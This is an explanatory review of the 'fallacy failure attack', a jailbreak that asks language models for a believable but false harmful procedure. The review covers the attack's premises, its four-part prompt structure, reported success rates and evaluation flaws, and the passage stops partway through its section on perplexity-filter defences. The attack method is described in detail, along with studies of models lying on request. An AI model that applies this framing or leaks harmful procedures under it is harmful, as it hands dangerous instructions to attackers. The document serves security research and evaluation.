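# The Fallacy Failure Attack: Asking Language Models for Deliberately False Procedures

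## What is the fallacy failure attack, and how does it differ from attacks that hide a request or distract the model?

The fallacy failure attack (FFA) is a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to produce content it would normally refuse. The attacker asks the model for a false but believable version of a harmful procedure. The researchers who devised it report that the model often gives the real procedure instead and labels it false.

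The attack comes from *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers* (2024), by Yue Zhou, Henry Peng Zou and Barbara Di Eugenio of the University of Illinois Chicago and Yang Zhang of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in July 2024, published it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing, and posted a revised version in May 2025. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, Vicuna and Llama 3, all now several generations old.

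### Safety training, refusals and access

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, which gives it a wide range of abilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out that some of these abilities are harmful or unwanted. Developers therefore train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to give the kind of answers people prefer. Safety training is the part of this further training that curbs harmful output. Its most visible result is refusal, as when a user asks for help with a crime and the model declines.

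Which requests a model refuses depends on how its developers trained it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company trained its models before GPT-5 (2025) either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt appeared. Those models therefore gave a complete answer to a prompt that appeared benign, even when the answer could do harm. For GPT-5, the company switched to training that penalises unsafe answers, however innocent the prompt. FFA changes how harmful the prompt appears, so it is best suited to models trained the older way. Training on the answer should in principle make the attack harder, because a real procedure is still harmful when the prompt calls it false.

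Models now also have defenses beyond refusal training. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against four leading models. It found no widely reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Protection in 2026 is thus very uneven, and how well a jailbreak worked on 2024 models is weak evidence of how well it would work on any particular model today.

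*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) uses *x* for a harmful prompt and *y* for the model's refusal. The attacker turns *x* into a new prompt *x′*, and the attack succeeds if the model's new output *y′* is unsafe. Jailbreaks differ mostly in how they turn *x* into *x′* and in what the attacker needs to know about the model to do it.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can inspect its internal states. The attacker can use this access to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward compliance. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Definitions differ on whether a black-box attacker may also see the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. *Addition by Subtraction* allows this, whereas the survey *SoK* (2025) classes such access as gray-box, an intermediate category.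 FFA needs only the text of the answer, so it is black-box under either definition. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, since they go through the same interface as normal use.

### The two premises

Zhou and colleagues explain the attack with two premises. First, a false procedure for doing harm presumably does not work, so a request for one looks harmless and the model does not refuse it. Second, they say the model cannot invent a convincing falsehood on request, so it gives the true answer while labelling it wrong. They call reasoning that is deliberately wrong but made to look right "fallacious reasoning". A "leak" is a correct answer that the model gives instead, labelled as wrong.

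The second premise came from a pilot study on harmless questions. When asked for a wrong solution to a school arithmetic problem, for example, models often solved it correctly and then said the solution was wrong.

Arithmetic also shows why the attack, as its inventors explain it, needs both premises. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse arithmetic problems, and a user who wants one solved asks for a wrong but believable solution. If the model recognizes the trick and refuses, the user gains nothing. If the model complies and succeeds in producing a wrong solution, the user gets a wrong number. The user gets the right number only if the model complies but fails to produce a wrong solution.

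In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, where answers are easy to check, and then attacked them with eight known jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Evidently, a jailbreak can get a model to answer without getting a correct answer. FFA's first premise supports only the claim that the model will answer, so the case for the answer being correct rests entirely on the second premise.

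The first premise can fail too. Llama 3 tended to reject any instruction to create false content, harmful or not, and a model that does this blocks the attack at the outset.

The paper states the second premise in both a weaker and a stronger form. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that models "have difficulties" with fallacious reasoning and "tend to leak" honest answers, and a few lines later that the model "cannot fabricate fallacious solutions". The attack requires only the weaker form, since a model that leaks half the time is still dangerous. An answer can also be harmful without being a complete leak. A procedure with one planted mistake among otherwise correct steps would satisfy the prompt and still reveal most of what the attacker wanted. However, a leak and a competent fake come with the same label, so the attacker cannot tell from the answer alone which one they have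 received, and someone who could tell them apart would have less need to ask.

NIST divides jailbreaks written by hand into two categories. Some exploit competing objectives, where a model's tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. Others exploit mismatched generalisation, where the input lies outside what safety training covered but the model can still understand it. FFA's first premise looks like mismatched generalisation, because the model learned to refuse requests for harmful procedures but perhaps saw few requests for false ones. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that the weakness appears in situations that training has not adequately covered. The second premise is harder to place because it concerns something the model supposedly cannot do, and neither category covers an inability.

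### The four parts of the prompt

An FFA prompt is a single message with up to four parts. The attacker does not have to build up to the request over a conversation, as in some jailbreaks, or run a second language model to rewrite the prompt until it works.

The harmful query states plainly what the attacker wants, and a model will nearly always refuse it on its own. The prompt combines it with a request for a fallacious procedure, which asks for false steps toward that goal. Both premises depend on this request, because it makes the prompt look harmless and sets the task at which the model is meant to fail. Zhou and colleagues treat it as the core of the attack and report that many of the other components can be removed as long as it remains.

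The deceptiveness requirement means that the false answer must be believable. Without it, a model could satisfy the prompt with nonsense. It could answer an arithmetic problem with a random wrong number, which reveals nothing about the correct method. A worked solution that has to convince a reader must stay close to that method, so the requirement pushes the model's answer toward the truth.

The scene and purpose, an optional part of the prompt, gives the model a role or story to work within and an innocent reason for requesting the false procedure. Zhou and colleagues varied this part, preparing three versions based on common sense and earlier work.

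### Hiding, distracting and asking for a falsehood

Most older attacks turn *x* into *x′* by changing the request or its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues compared FFA with four of them. GCG and AutoDAN use optimisation to search for text that makes the model more likely to comply. ArtPrompt disguises the words that would reveal the request. DeepInception places the request inside nested layers of fiction.

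Another family of attacks distracts the model. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, hide the request in a complicated, unrelated task so that the model is less able to recognise and reject it. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion*, hide the intent in reasoning tasks, aiming to cause what they call cognitive overload.

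In its simplest form, the fallacy failure attack (FFA) states the harmful query in plain words and differs from a direct request only in asking for a false answer. It doesn't hide the query or surround it with an unrelated task to distract the model. Because the prompt reads as ordinary prose, a perplexity filter, which checks for unnatural text, is unlikely to flag it.

The difference affects what a developer would have to fix. The model must learn to recognise the request underneath a disguise, and to keep a request in view while it handles any distractions. Neither skill would help much against FFA if the paper's explanation of the attack is right. The model can easily identify the subject of the request and still comply, because the request is for something false. Its training has not taught it that a request for a false procedure may produce a true one.

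The two approaches may also differ in the quality of the answers they produce. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that when jailbreaks fail, it is commonly because the answer is unhelpful. Irrelevant material in the prompt draws the model away from the harmful intent, but it also makes the relevant part of the answer short, vague or empty. Heavy disguise had a similar effect even when the model understood the request. FFA adds much less irrelevant material, so on this reasoning its answers should suffer less. Zhou and colleagues give an example consistent with this. For the same harmful request, DeepInception produced an answer full of science-fiction terms, while FFA produced factual, detailed steps followed by an incoherent explanation of why they were false. They hypothesize that a fictional frame makes the answer itself more fictional. But the example is a single pair of outputs,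 chosen for illustration.

Zhou and colleagues compare their attack with DeepInception. Their review of earlier jailbreaks covers optimised prompts, hand-made prompts and conversations over several turns, but they do not discuss distraction attacks. The comparison with those attacks comes from reading the papers side by side.

The line between FFA and related attacks is blurred, mainly by the scene and purpose in the full prompt. These put the model in a role or a story, and NIST lists role-play among the established manual techniques. One of the prompt's three versions reuses the fictional setting of DeepInception. Some of the full prompt's success may therefore come from the borrowed story rather than the request for a falsehood, and only tests that remove each part separately can show how much. Role-play does not seem to be essential, though. For Claude-3, which belongs to a family of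 models trained to resist role-play, Zhou and colleagues wrote a variant that drops the background story but keeps the request for fallacious reasoning.

The fallacy failure attack also overlaps with attacks that distract the model, because producing a convincing falsehood is a demanding task added to the harmful query. This extra work, rather than the apparent harmlessness of a false answer, could be the main reason the refusal weakens. An equally demanding task unrelated to falsehood should weaken refusals about as much if distraction is the cause, but not if apparent harmlessness is.

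## Can language models really not give a wrong answer on request?

Zhou and colleagues ran the pilot study behind the attack's second premise on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with 100 questions drawn at random from each of four standard test sets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems. MATH contains competition problems, and they took 20 from each of its five difficulty levels. HotPotQA asks factual questions that require combining several facts, and ProofWriter gives a set of facts and rules and asks what follows from them. They chose the harder questions from HotPotQA and ProofWriter.

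The model answered every question in two modes. In the honest mode, the prompt included a standard phrase that makes a model reason step by step. In the fallacious mode, the prompt asked for a step-by-step but fallacious solution and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Zhou and colleagues then checked the answers against the correct ones. If the model could err at will, its accuracy should have been much lower in the fallacious mode, but the two accuracies were similar on all four test sets. Zhou and colleagues show them in a bar chart but give no figures in the text, where they describe accuracy in the fallacious mode only as "almost as high". With 100 questions per set, sampling error alone could move each accuracy by up to about ten percentage points either way.

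"The Fallacy Failure Attack" gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3. The model rewrote the sum as 3/6 + 2/6 and got 5/6, which is right. When it then had to say which step was wrong, it chose the addition and explained that the correct sum "should be 5/6, not 5/6". In a HotPotQA example, the model correctly worked out that the author of *Fifty Shades Freed* is English. It then objected that an author need not share the nationality of her pen name, but gave no fact to support this.

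### Other explanations for the result

A fallacious solution can have a correct answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is an invalid method, but it gives the correct answer, 1/4. Zhou and colleagues wanted reasoning that also led to a false answer, but the prompts in their published examples ask only for a fallacious solution. A model that deliberately included a bad step and still reached the right number would have done what the prompt asked, yet the accuracy score would have counted its answer as a leak. This objection does not apply to the arithmetic example, because every step in it is correct. The accuracies do not show how many of the other answers also had only correct steps.

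The prompt also told the model to point out its own error, so the model did not have to hide it. The pilot therefore showed whether GPT-3.5 makes mistakes on request, but little about whether it can deceive.

Accuracy is a poor measure of lying when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on true-or-false questions. A perfect liar would always give the opposite of its honest answer, so it would be right whenever its honest answer was wrong, which is 40% of the time. Accuracies of 60% when honest and 40% when lying would look like a partial leak even though the model had leaked nothing. More generally, if a model is right with probability *p* on questions with *k* possible answers, and lies by picking at random among the answers it thinks are wrong, its lies are right with probability (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). For *p* = 0.6, that is 40% with two possible answers,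 20% with three and close to zero when the answer can be any number or name.

ProofWriter has one version with two labels (true and false) and another that adds a third (unknown), and Zhou and colleagues do not state which they used. The other three test sets mostly have open answers, so this objection does not affect most of the pilot.

Zhou and colleagues also write that models leak honest answers but "believe them to be false". Their evidence is the label that the model writes, but the prompt demanded a wrong step, so the model had to name one whatever its internal state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the general mistake with a guessing game. A model "secretly" picks a number, replies only that it has done so, and names the number several turns later. When the last question is rerun on the same conversation, the model can name a different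 number each time, so it cannot have settled on one earlier. Likewise, a model may make up the explanation it writes after its solution to fit the request. Zhou and colleagues come close to this view when they observe that the model picked a correct step at random and made no "actual logical judgment", which would mean that the label is not evidence of a belief.

Other researchers measure belief without relying on such labels. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, who built a lie detector for language models, count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gives the right answer when asked normally. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, and also uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Models trained on wrong answers produced wrong answers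 in free text but still assigned higher probabilities to the correct options. A model's statements about an answer can therefore differ from what it represents internally, and the pilot recorded only the statements.

### Wrong, or wrong and believable?

Zhou and colleagues' own paper contains some of the evidence against the strong claim. They report that without the deceptiveness requirement, a model could produce answers that were "too naively fictional". A model that writes an obviously fictional procedure has given a wrong answer on request. This suggests a weaker reading of the pilot, in which models can give wrong answers but have difficulty making them believable.

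The paper's tests of the prompt's parts, run on a quarter of its harmful requests, give this reading some support. When the prompt had no scene or purpose, adding the deceptiveness requirement raised Gemini-Pro's average harmfulness score from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 5. When the prompt stated a purpose but no scene, adding it made almost no difference. The GPT-3.5 figures are unusable because they contradict each other. If 55% of answers had the top score of 5, the average could not be as low as the reported 2.52. In any case, the harmfulness score does not measure whether an answer is true.

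The pilot counted only whether the answer was right. A better test would score wrongness and believability separately. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) does so with a scale on which a convincing lie scores 9, a less convincing one 6 and gibberish 3.

### Giving a wrong answer

Newer models readily give wrong answers on request, and even GPT-3.5 could do so when the task was simple. When Pacchiardi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to lie about the capital of France, it gave the implausible answer "New York City".

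GPT-3.5-turbo could also produce believable wrong answers if they were short. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026), it wrote the wrong options for multiple-choice questions from six science, medicine and general-knowledge test sets. Its options repeated the correct answer in at most 0.34% of cases, or 1.17% when the worked examples in the prompt omitted the correct answers. Six experts rated a sample of 30 questions and found the model's best options slightly more misleading than human-written ones (3.5 against 3.3 out of 5). However, the main prompts supplied the correct answer, so the model only had to avoid it, and an option takes a few words while a solution takes several steps. The check for repeated answers also counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a correct answer in different words.

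*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models that reason in writing before they answer. Each model answered a set of 210 four-option questions at least 11 times, without being given the correct answers. The models were right at least 99.9% of the time when told to play a truth-teller. When told to play a liar, they chose a wrong option 96.3% (Gemma-4-e4b), 97.3% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 97.5% (Qwen-3.5-9b) of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing. In the written reasoning, the model often identifies the correct option, rules it out and picks another.

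The study is also relevant to Zhou and colleagues' argument that lying is harder than telling the truth, since a liar must find the right answer, avoid it and make a wrong one look right. Truthful answers took 10% less reasoning than lies in Gemma, 51% less in GPT-OSS and 68% less in Qwen. But when the prompt told the models to answer without regard for the truth, they wrote about as much reasoning as for lies, or more. The extra reasoning may therefore come partly from working out how to play an unusual role.

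These models may have succeeded where GPT-3.5 failed partly because they had room to reason before answering. In the pilot, GPT-3.5 wrote its solution straight into the answer, so it had no separate place to work out the truth and then plan an error. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that models lied more often when the prompt gave them a private chain of thought.

### Writing a wrong solution

A wrong worked solution is closer to what models were asked for in the pilot. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues needed thousands of them to study whether training a model on answers it disbelieves makes it behave badly in general. They had Qwen and Gemma models write wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K, one of the pilot's test sets. Their prompt was much more explicit than the pilot's. It instructed the model to get one step wrong in a natural way, carry the wrong value through the remaining steps and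 never compute the correct answer, and it defined a solution with the true answer as a failure.

The researchers discarded any solution whose final number was correct, so the finished data cannot show how often the models leaked the correct answer. But after up to three rounds of rewriting to make the solutions worse, they had enough wrong ones to fill five levels of wrongness with 1,672 questions each. This does not replicate the pilot, because they did not give a newer model the pilot's prompt. It shows that even Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, can write wrong solutions to school arithmetic when the instructions say exactly what to do.

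Three of the model's solutions to one problem show why it is difficult to be both wrong and believable. The problem asks for 90% of half of 240, which is 108. In the mildest version, the model halved 240 to get 120 and correctly set up 120 × 0.90, but gave the result as 110. A reader could easily miss the slip, but the solution shows the entire correct method. In a middle version, the model used 360 instead of 120 and reached 324. In the worst version, it started from 10% of 480 but then multiplied 480 by 0.5, so the solution contradicts itself. The believable version also reveals the most, although a single wrong step in a harmful procedure might make the whole procedure useless.

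### Making realistic mistakes

Education researchers ask models for the specific mistake a real student would make, which is a more demanding task. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) compared how well models solve mathematics questions with how well they simulate students answering them. One model's accuracy fell from 92.4% when solving to 66.3% when simulating, and another's fell from 74.1% to 40.6%. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated students' most common wrong answer matched real students' on only about 31–47% of questions, modestly better than chance. Most of the models that were weaker at mathematics simulated students better.

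One explanation is that a model cannot set aside what it knows. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot "unknow" a method they have learned, so expert reasoning still shapes their answers when they play a novice. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this a "competence paradox", in which a capable model's habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the instruction to be weak. The problem resembles what Zhou and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5, but it is a much smaller failing, because a simulated student who makes the wrong kind of mistake still gives a wrong answer.

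Better training and instructions both reduce the problem. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites evidence that further training makes simulated students substantially more faithful. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of programming errors by default, but a realistic one when the prompt described common errors and their frequencies. The pilot, by contrast, tried only one vague instruction.

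### Convincing a reader

How believable a falsehood is also depends on who reads it. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had Claude-3.5 write arguments for wrong options and showed them to 17 other models acting as judges. The arguments lowered the judges' accuracy, and they did not need to be careful to do so. Short endorsements, such as a remark that most experts agree, lowered it the most, and longer chains of reasoning lowered it somewhat less.

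In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 rewrite false personal stories to fool a classifier trained to detect lies. It succeeded with 90.6% of them, compared with 52.7% for human writers. It did far worse than the human writers at making true stories look false, succeeding with 4.2% compared with their 52.2%. Since people had written the original stories, the result is more about the style of a falsehood than the ability to invent one.

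Models do much worse when the reader can ask questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and told it to defend a wrong option for each. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, could challenge it for up to 12 rounds. Sonnet never switched to the correct answer, but Haiku accepted only 12 of the wrong ones (6.1%). When the researchers told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

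In ordinary runs, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes (14.9%). Honest mistakes may be more convincing than deliberate ones, but they probably came from harder questions, where Haiku was also less able to spot an error.

Some researchers deliberately ask models for wrong answers. In one method from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a "sneaky" model writes a detailed solution with a wrong final answer and tries to make a second model as confident in it as possible. An FFA prompt demands less, because it asks for one believable text that the model never has to defend.

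## How often did the attack succeed, and were the leaked answers true?

Zhou and colleagues tested FFA on 160 harmful requests. Fifty came from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, and 110 came from HEx-PHI, which covers eleven categories that developers' usage policies prohibit. The paper also gives results for the four rival attacks and for the plain harmful request, which succeeded at most 6% of the time.

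The paper uses three metrics. The bypass rate is the share of requests that the model does not refuse. A program detects refusals by searching each response for stock phrases, such as an apology for being unable to help. A model can avoid these phrases and still give off-topic or ethical advice, so GPT-4 also scores every response for harmfulness from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). The attack success rate is the share of responses that score 5. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same three metrics in *ArtPrompt*. They counted only a score of 5 as a success because they thought models could label extreme harm consistently, while milder cases were more subjective.

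The table gives the attack success rates for FFA and the two other attacks that need only the text of a model's replies.

| Model | FFA | ArtPrompt | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.1% | 78% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73.1% | 76% | 78% |
| Vicuna-7b | 90.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.4% | 28.7% | 10.0% |

FFA was the most successful attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. It came slightly behind both rivals on Gemini-Pro, and slightly behind ArtPrompt on Llama 3, which tends to refuse any request for false content. FFA got past refusals more often than it earned the top score of 5. For example, GPT-4 answered 96.3% of the FFA prompts without a stock refusal, but only 73.8% of its responses scored 5.

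These figures are out of date, and GPT-3.5 was an especially easy target. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 other published attacks on ten models under a single set-up. On GPT-3.5, the attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, and even the weakest succeeded 50% of the time. The average was 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. FFA is also a fixed template, and such attacks do poorly against recent models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the weakest of four families of attack. They did worse than one-shot persuasion, which succeeded in only 3.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5.

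### How fair was the comparison?

The figures for the competing attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro came from earlier work. They are identical to those of Jiang and colleagues, who used only 50 AdvBench requests. FFA's figures cover all 160 requests, so the attacks faced different sets of questions. With 50 requests, chance alone can easily move a success rate by ten points. Chance could therefore explain FFA's ten-point lead over ArtPrompt on GPT-3.5 and its small deficits on Gemini-Pro, but not its 42-point lead on GPT-4.

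The comparison is fairer on Vicuna and Llama 3, where the other attacks appear to have been rerun on the same 160 requests. GCG came closest to FFA on Vicuna, with 66.2%. ArtPrompt did badly on Vicuna because it hides words in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), which Vicuna could not read.

For each request, Zhou and colleagues also ran three versions of the FFA prompt, each with a different scene and purpose, and kept the response with the highest harmfulness score. ArtPrompt had several tries too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains how much repetition helps. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of three succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. A prompt that worked 51% of the time would then reach FFA's 88.1% on GPT-3.5, and one that worked 36% of the time would reach its 73.8% on GPT-4. Tries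 at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so FFA's single-try success rates are probably higher than 51% and 36%, but the main results do not include them.

The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. In one test on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception one try and an attack that rewrites the request five separate searches, and the rewriting attack led by 32 points. When they gave DeepInception five tries and the rewriting attack one search, DeepInception led by 50 points.

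GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 (54%) is oddly higher than its bypass rate (30%), so at least 24% of the responses contained a refusal phrase and still got the top score for harm. Jiang and colleagues' paper reports the same two figures, both measured on the same 50 requests, so the mismatch did not come from merging two sets of data. Either the phrase list caught responses that apologised and then complied, or GPT-4 gave top scores to some refusals.

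Phrase matching can also overcount successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching, but only 2.7% according to a model that graded the content. Many of Vicuna's responses were just translations of the request back into English.

The comparison on Claude-3 has a more serious problem. The paper reports success rates of 29.4% for the adapted version of FFA, 20% for ArtPrompt, 4% for GCG, and 0% for AutoDAN and DeepInception. But the figures for the rival attacks match those Jiang and colleagues reported for Claude 2, an older model. The row labelled DeepInception contains their results for a different attack, PAIR. The 20% is for ArtPrompt's weaker setting, which uses a single font. Its stronger setting, which the paper used for the GPT-3.5, GPT-4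 and Gemini-Pro comparisons, scored 52% on Claude 2. The 29.4% may accurately measure FFA's success rate, but it does not show that FFA beat ArtPrompt on Claude.

### Removing parts of the prompt

Zhou and colleagues tested the prompt's parts by keeping the request for a false procedure in every version and trying each combination of the other parts. With only 40 requests, a single response changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

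| Scene | Purpose | Deceptiveness requirement | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 55% | 30% |
| no | no | yes | 52.5% | 65% |
| no | yes | no | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| no | yes | yes | 65% | 57.5% |
| yes | no | no | 32.5% | 45% |
| yes | no | yes | 35% | 57.5% |
| yes | yes | no | 47.5% | 45% |
| yes | yes | yes | 77.5% | 60% |

The request for a false procedure accounts for much of the attack's success. On its own, it succeeded 55% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 30% on Gemini-Pro, compared with 0% and 6% for the plain harmful request. The full prompt succeeded 77.5% and 60% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the gains from the full prompt are probably real, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

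The 55% conflicts with the average harmfulness score reported beside it. But that average is the same as Gemini-Pro's for the same version of the prompt, which suggests it was copied by mistake. If so, the 55% may still be correct.

The other parts of the prompt did not consistently help. On GPT-3.5, adding a scene without a purpose lowered the success rate by about 20 points. On Gemini-Pro, the deceptiveness requirement alone did slightly better than the full prompt.

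Zhou and colleagues also tested adding a scene and purpose to the plain harmful request without asking for anything false. This mostly made little difference, but the fictional setting borrowed from DeepInception was effective by itself on GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro. Adding the request for a false procedure to that setting tended to make the responses even more harmful. Asking for a falsehood therefore seems to have an effect of its own, although the borrowed story may explain some of the full attack's success on those two models. None of the tests replaced the request for a falsehood with an equally demanding task, so they cannot rule out distraction as the cause.

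### Were the answers true?

The attack success rate measures how harmful a response looks, not whether it is true. This matters more for FFA than for most jailbreaks because the prompt asks for a false procedure that looks real. If a model does this well, most readers would take the result for genuine instructions, and GPT-4 could easily give it a 5. A high score could therefore mean that the model leaked a true answer or that it wrote a convincing fake, and only a leak supports the paper's explanation. Zhou and colleagues do not report having experts check the answers.

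Keeping the most harmful of three responses makes the problem worse, because it also favours responses that GPT-4 has overrated. If GPT-4 wrongly gave a 5 to one fake in ten, a model that wrote three fakes for a request would have a 27% chance of getting at least one 5.

The paper's most direct evidence that FFA's answers were true is a single comparison with DeepInception's science-fiction output, on a request about insider trading. The success rates only partly support the idea that a fictional frame makes the content fictional. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never refused DeepInception's prompts, but their answers seldom or never scored 5, as that idea would predict. But on Gemini-Pro, DeepInception's success rate was 78%, higher than FFA's.

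DeepInception's 0% on GPT-4 also depends on the definition of success. Fang and colleagues reproduced the attack on GPT-4 with a success rate of 42%, close to the 41.6% in the original DeepInception paper. They also used AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge, but they followed the original paper's criterion for success.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, a later paper, found that the GPT-4 rating method used for FFA is too generous. It compared GPT-4's ratings with the majority verdict of five graduate students on responses to five attacks. On average, GPT-4 rated about 39% of the responses as successes, while the students rated about 11% as successes. FFA was not one of the five attacks, so the same correction may not apply to it. Few of the failed responses in the study were factually wrong, but wrong answers could be much more common with FFA because, unlike those attacks, it asks for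 false information.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, studied a case much closer to FFA. They took 154 responses in which models had answered a harmful request with deliberate inaccuracies instead of refusing it. Five existing judging methods, all using Gemini 3 Flash, counted between 57% and 96% of these responses as successful jailbreaks. Letting the judge search the web barely changed the result of the simplest method. Wu and colleagues also built a stricter method, which splits a response into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks their order, but it still counted 42% of the responses as successes.

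They did not verify that each of the 154 responses was wrong. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore have been correct verdicts on models that tried to give a false answer but leaked a true one, an uncertainty that also applies to FFA.

A judge that is accurate on ordinary jailbreaks can still count deliberately inaccurate responses as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels and found that the most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. JADES wrongly counted only about 4% and 6% of failed responses as successes in Mu's two tests, but it counted 79% of the deliberately inaccurate responses as successes in the test by Wu and colleagues. The two studies ran JADES on different underlying models, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large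 gap.

A procedure can also fail because its steps are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues rearranged everyday how-to instructions so that at least one step came before a step it depended on. The verdict from StrongREJECT, a common scoring method, changed in only 1.5% of cases. If a model complied with an FFA prompt by swapping two steps, the resulting procedure could be useless and still count as a successful attack.

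Errors of this kind also affect published results. Wu and colleagues applied their stricter method to samples of responses that four public benchmarks had labelled as successes. It rejected 22%, 35% and 51% of the responses sampled from three of the benchmarks and none from the fourth. Mei, Liu and colleagues had already warned in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, errors that a model presents as fact.

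Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they needed no judge. They define the jailbreak tax as (*b* − *a*)/*b*, where *b* is the model's normal accuracy and *a* is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. The highest tax they report is 92%, which would reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to about 7%. The tax differed widely between attacks that were equally good at getting past refusals. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers reduced accuracy only slightly, while attacks that substantially rewrite the request reduced it the most.

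FFA's jailbreak tax is hard to predict. Leaving the harmful query in plain words should keep the tax low, but telling the model to be wrong could make it very high. The pilot study on GPT-3.5 suggests a low tax, since the model was about as accurate when asked for fallacious solutions as when asked for correct ones. But the model would have answered those questions anyway, so there was no refusal to overcome. Nikolić and colleagues did not include FFA among the eight attacks they tested.

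Fang and colleagues also did not reproduce FFA, and Nguyen and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) may include FFA, but its list of attacks is secret. Its scoring would suit FFA because it rates the practical help in a response separately from whether the response presents the harm as acceptable. A real procedure would therefore count as harmful even if the model called it false. However, the benchmark's automated judges flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe.

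Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They attribute this partly to different definitions of success and partly to newer models being less susceptible. Other researchers may have run FFA as a baseline, but a brief search found no independent replication of its results.

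## Which defences reduce the attack, and at what cost?

Zhou and colleagues tested FFA against three defences that screen or change a prompt before the model reads it. All three work best against attacks that depend on strange strings of characters, such as GCG.

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model predicts badly. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The perplexity of a prompt *X* with *t* tokens is

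PPL(*X*) = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the exponential. This must be a slip, because the filter's threshold was 175.57. With the exponential, a prompt reaches the threshold when its tokens have a typical probability of about 1 in 176. Without it, the probability would have to be about e⁻¹⁷⁶, and no real text comes near that.

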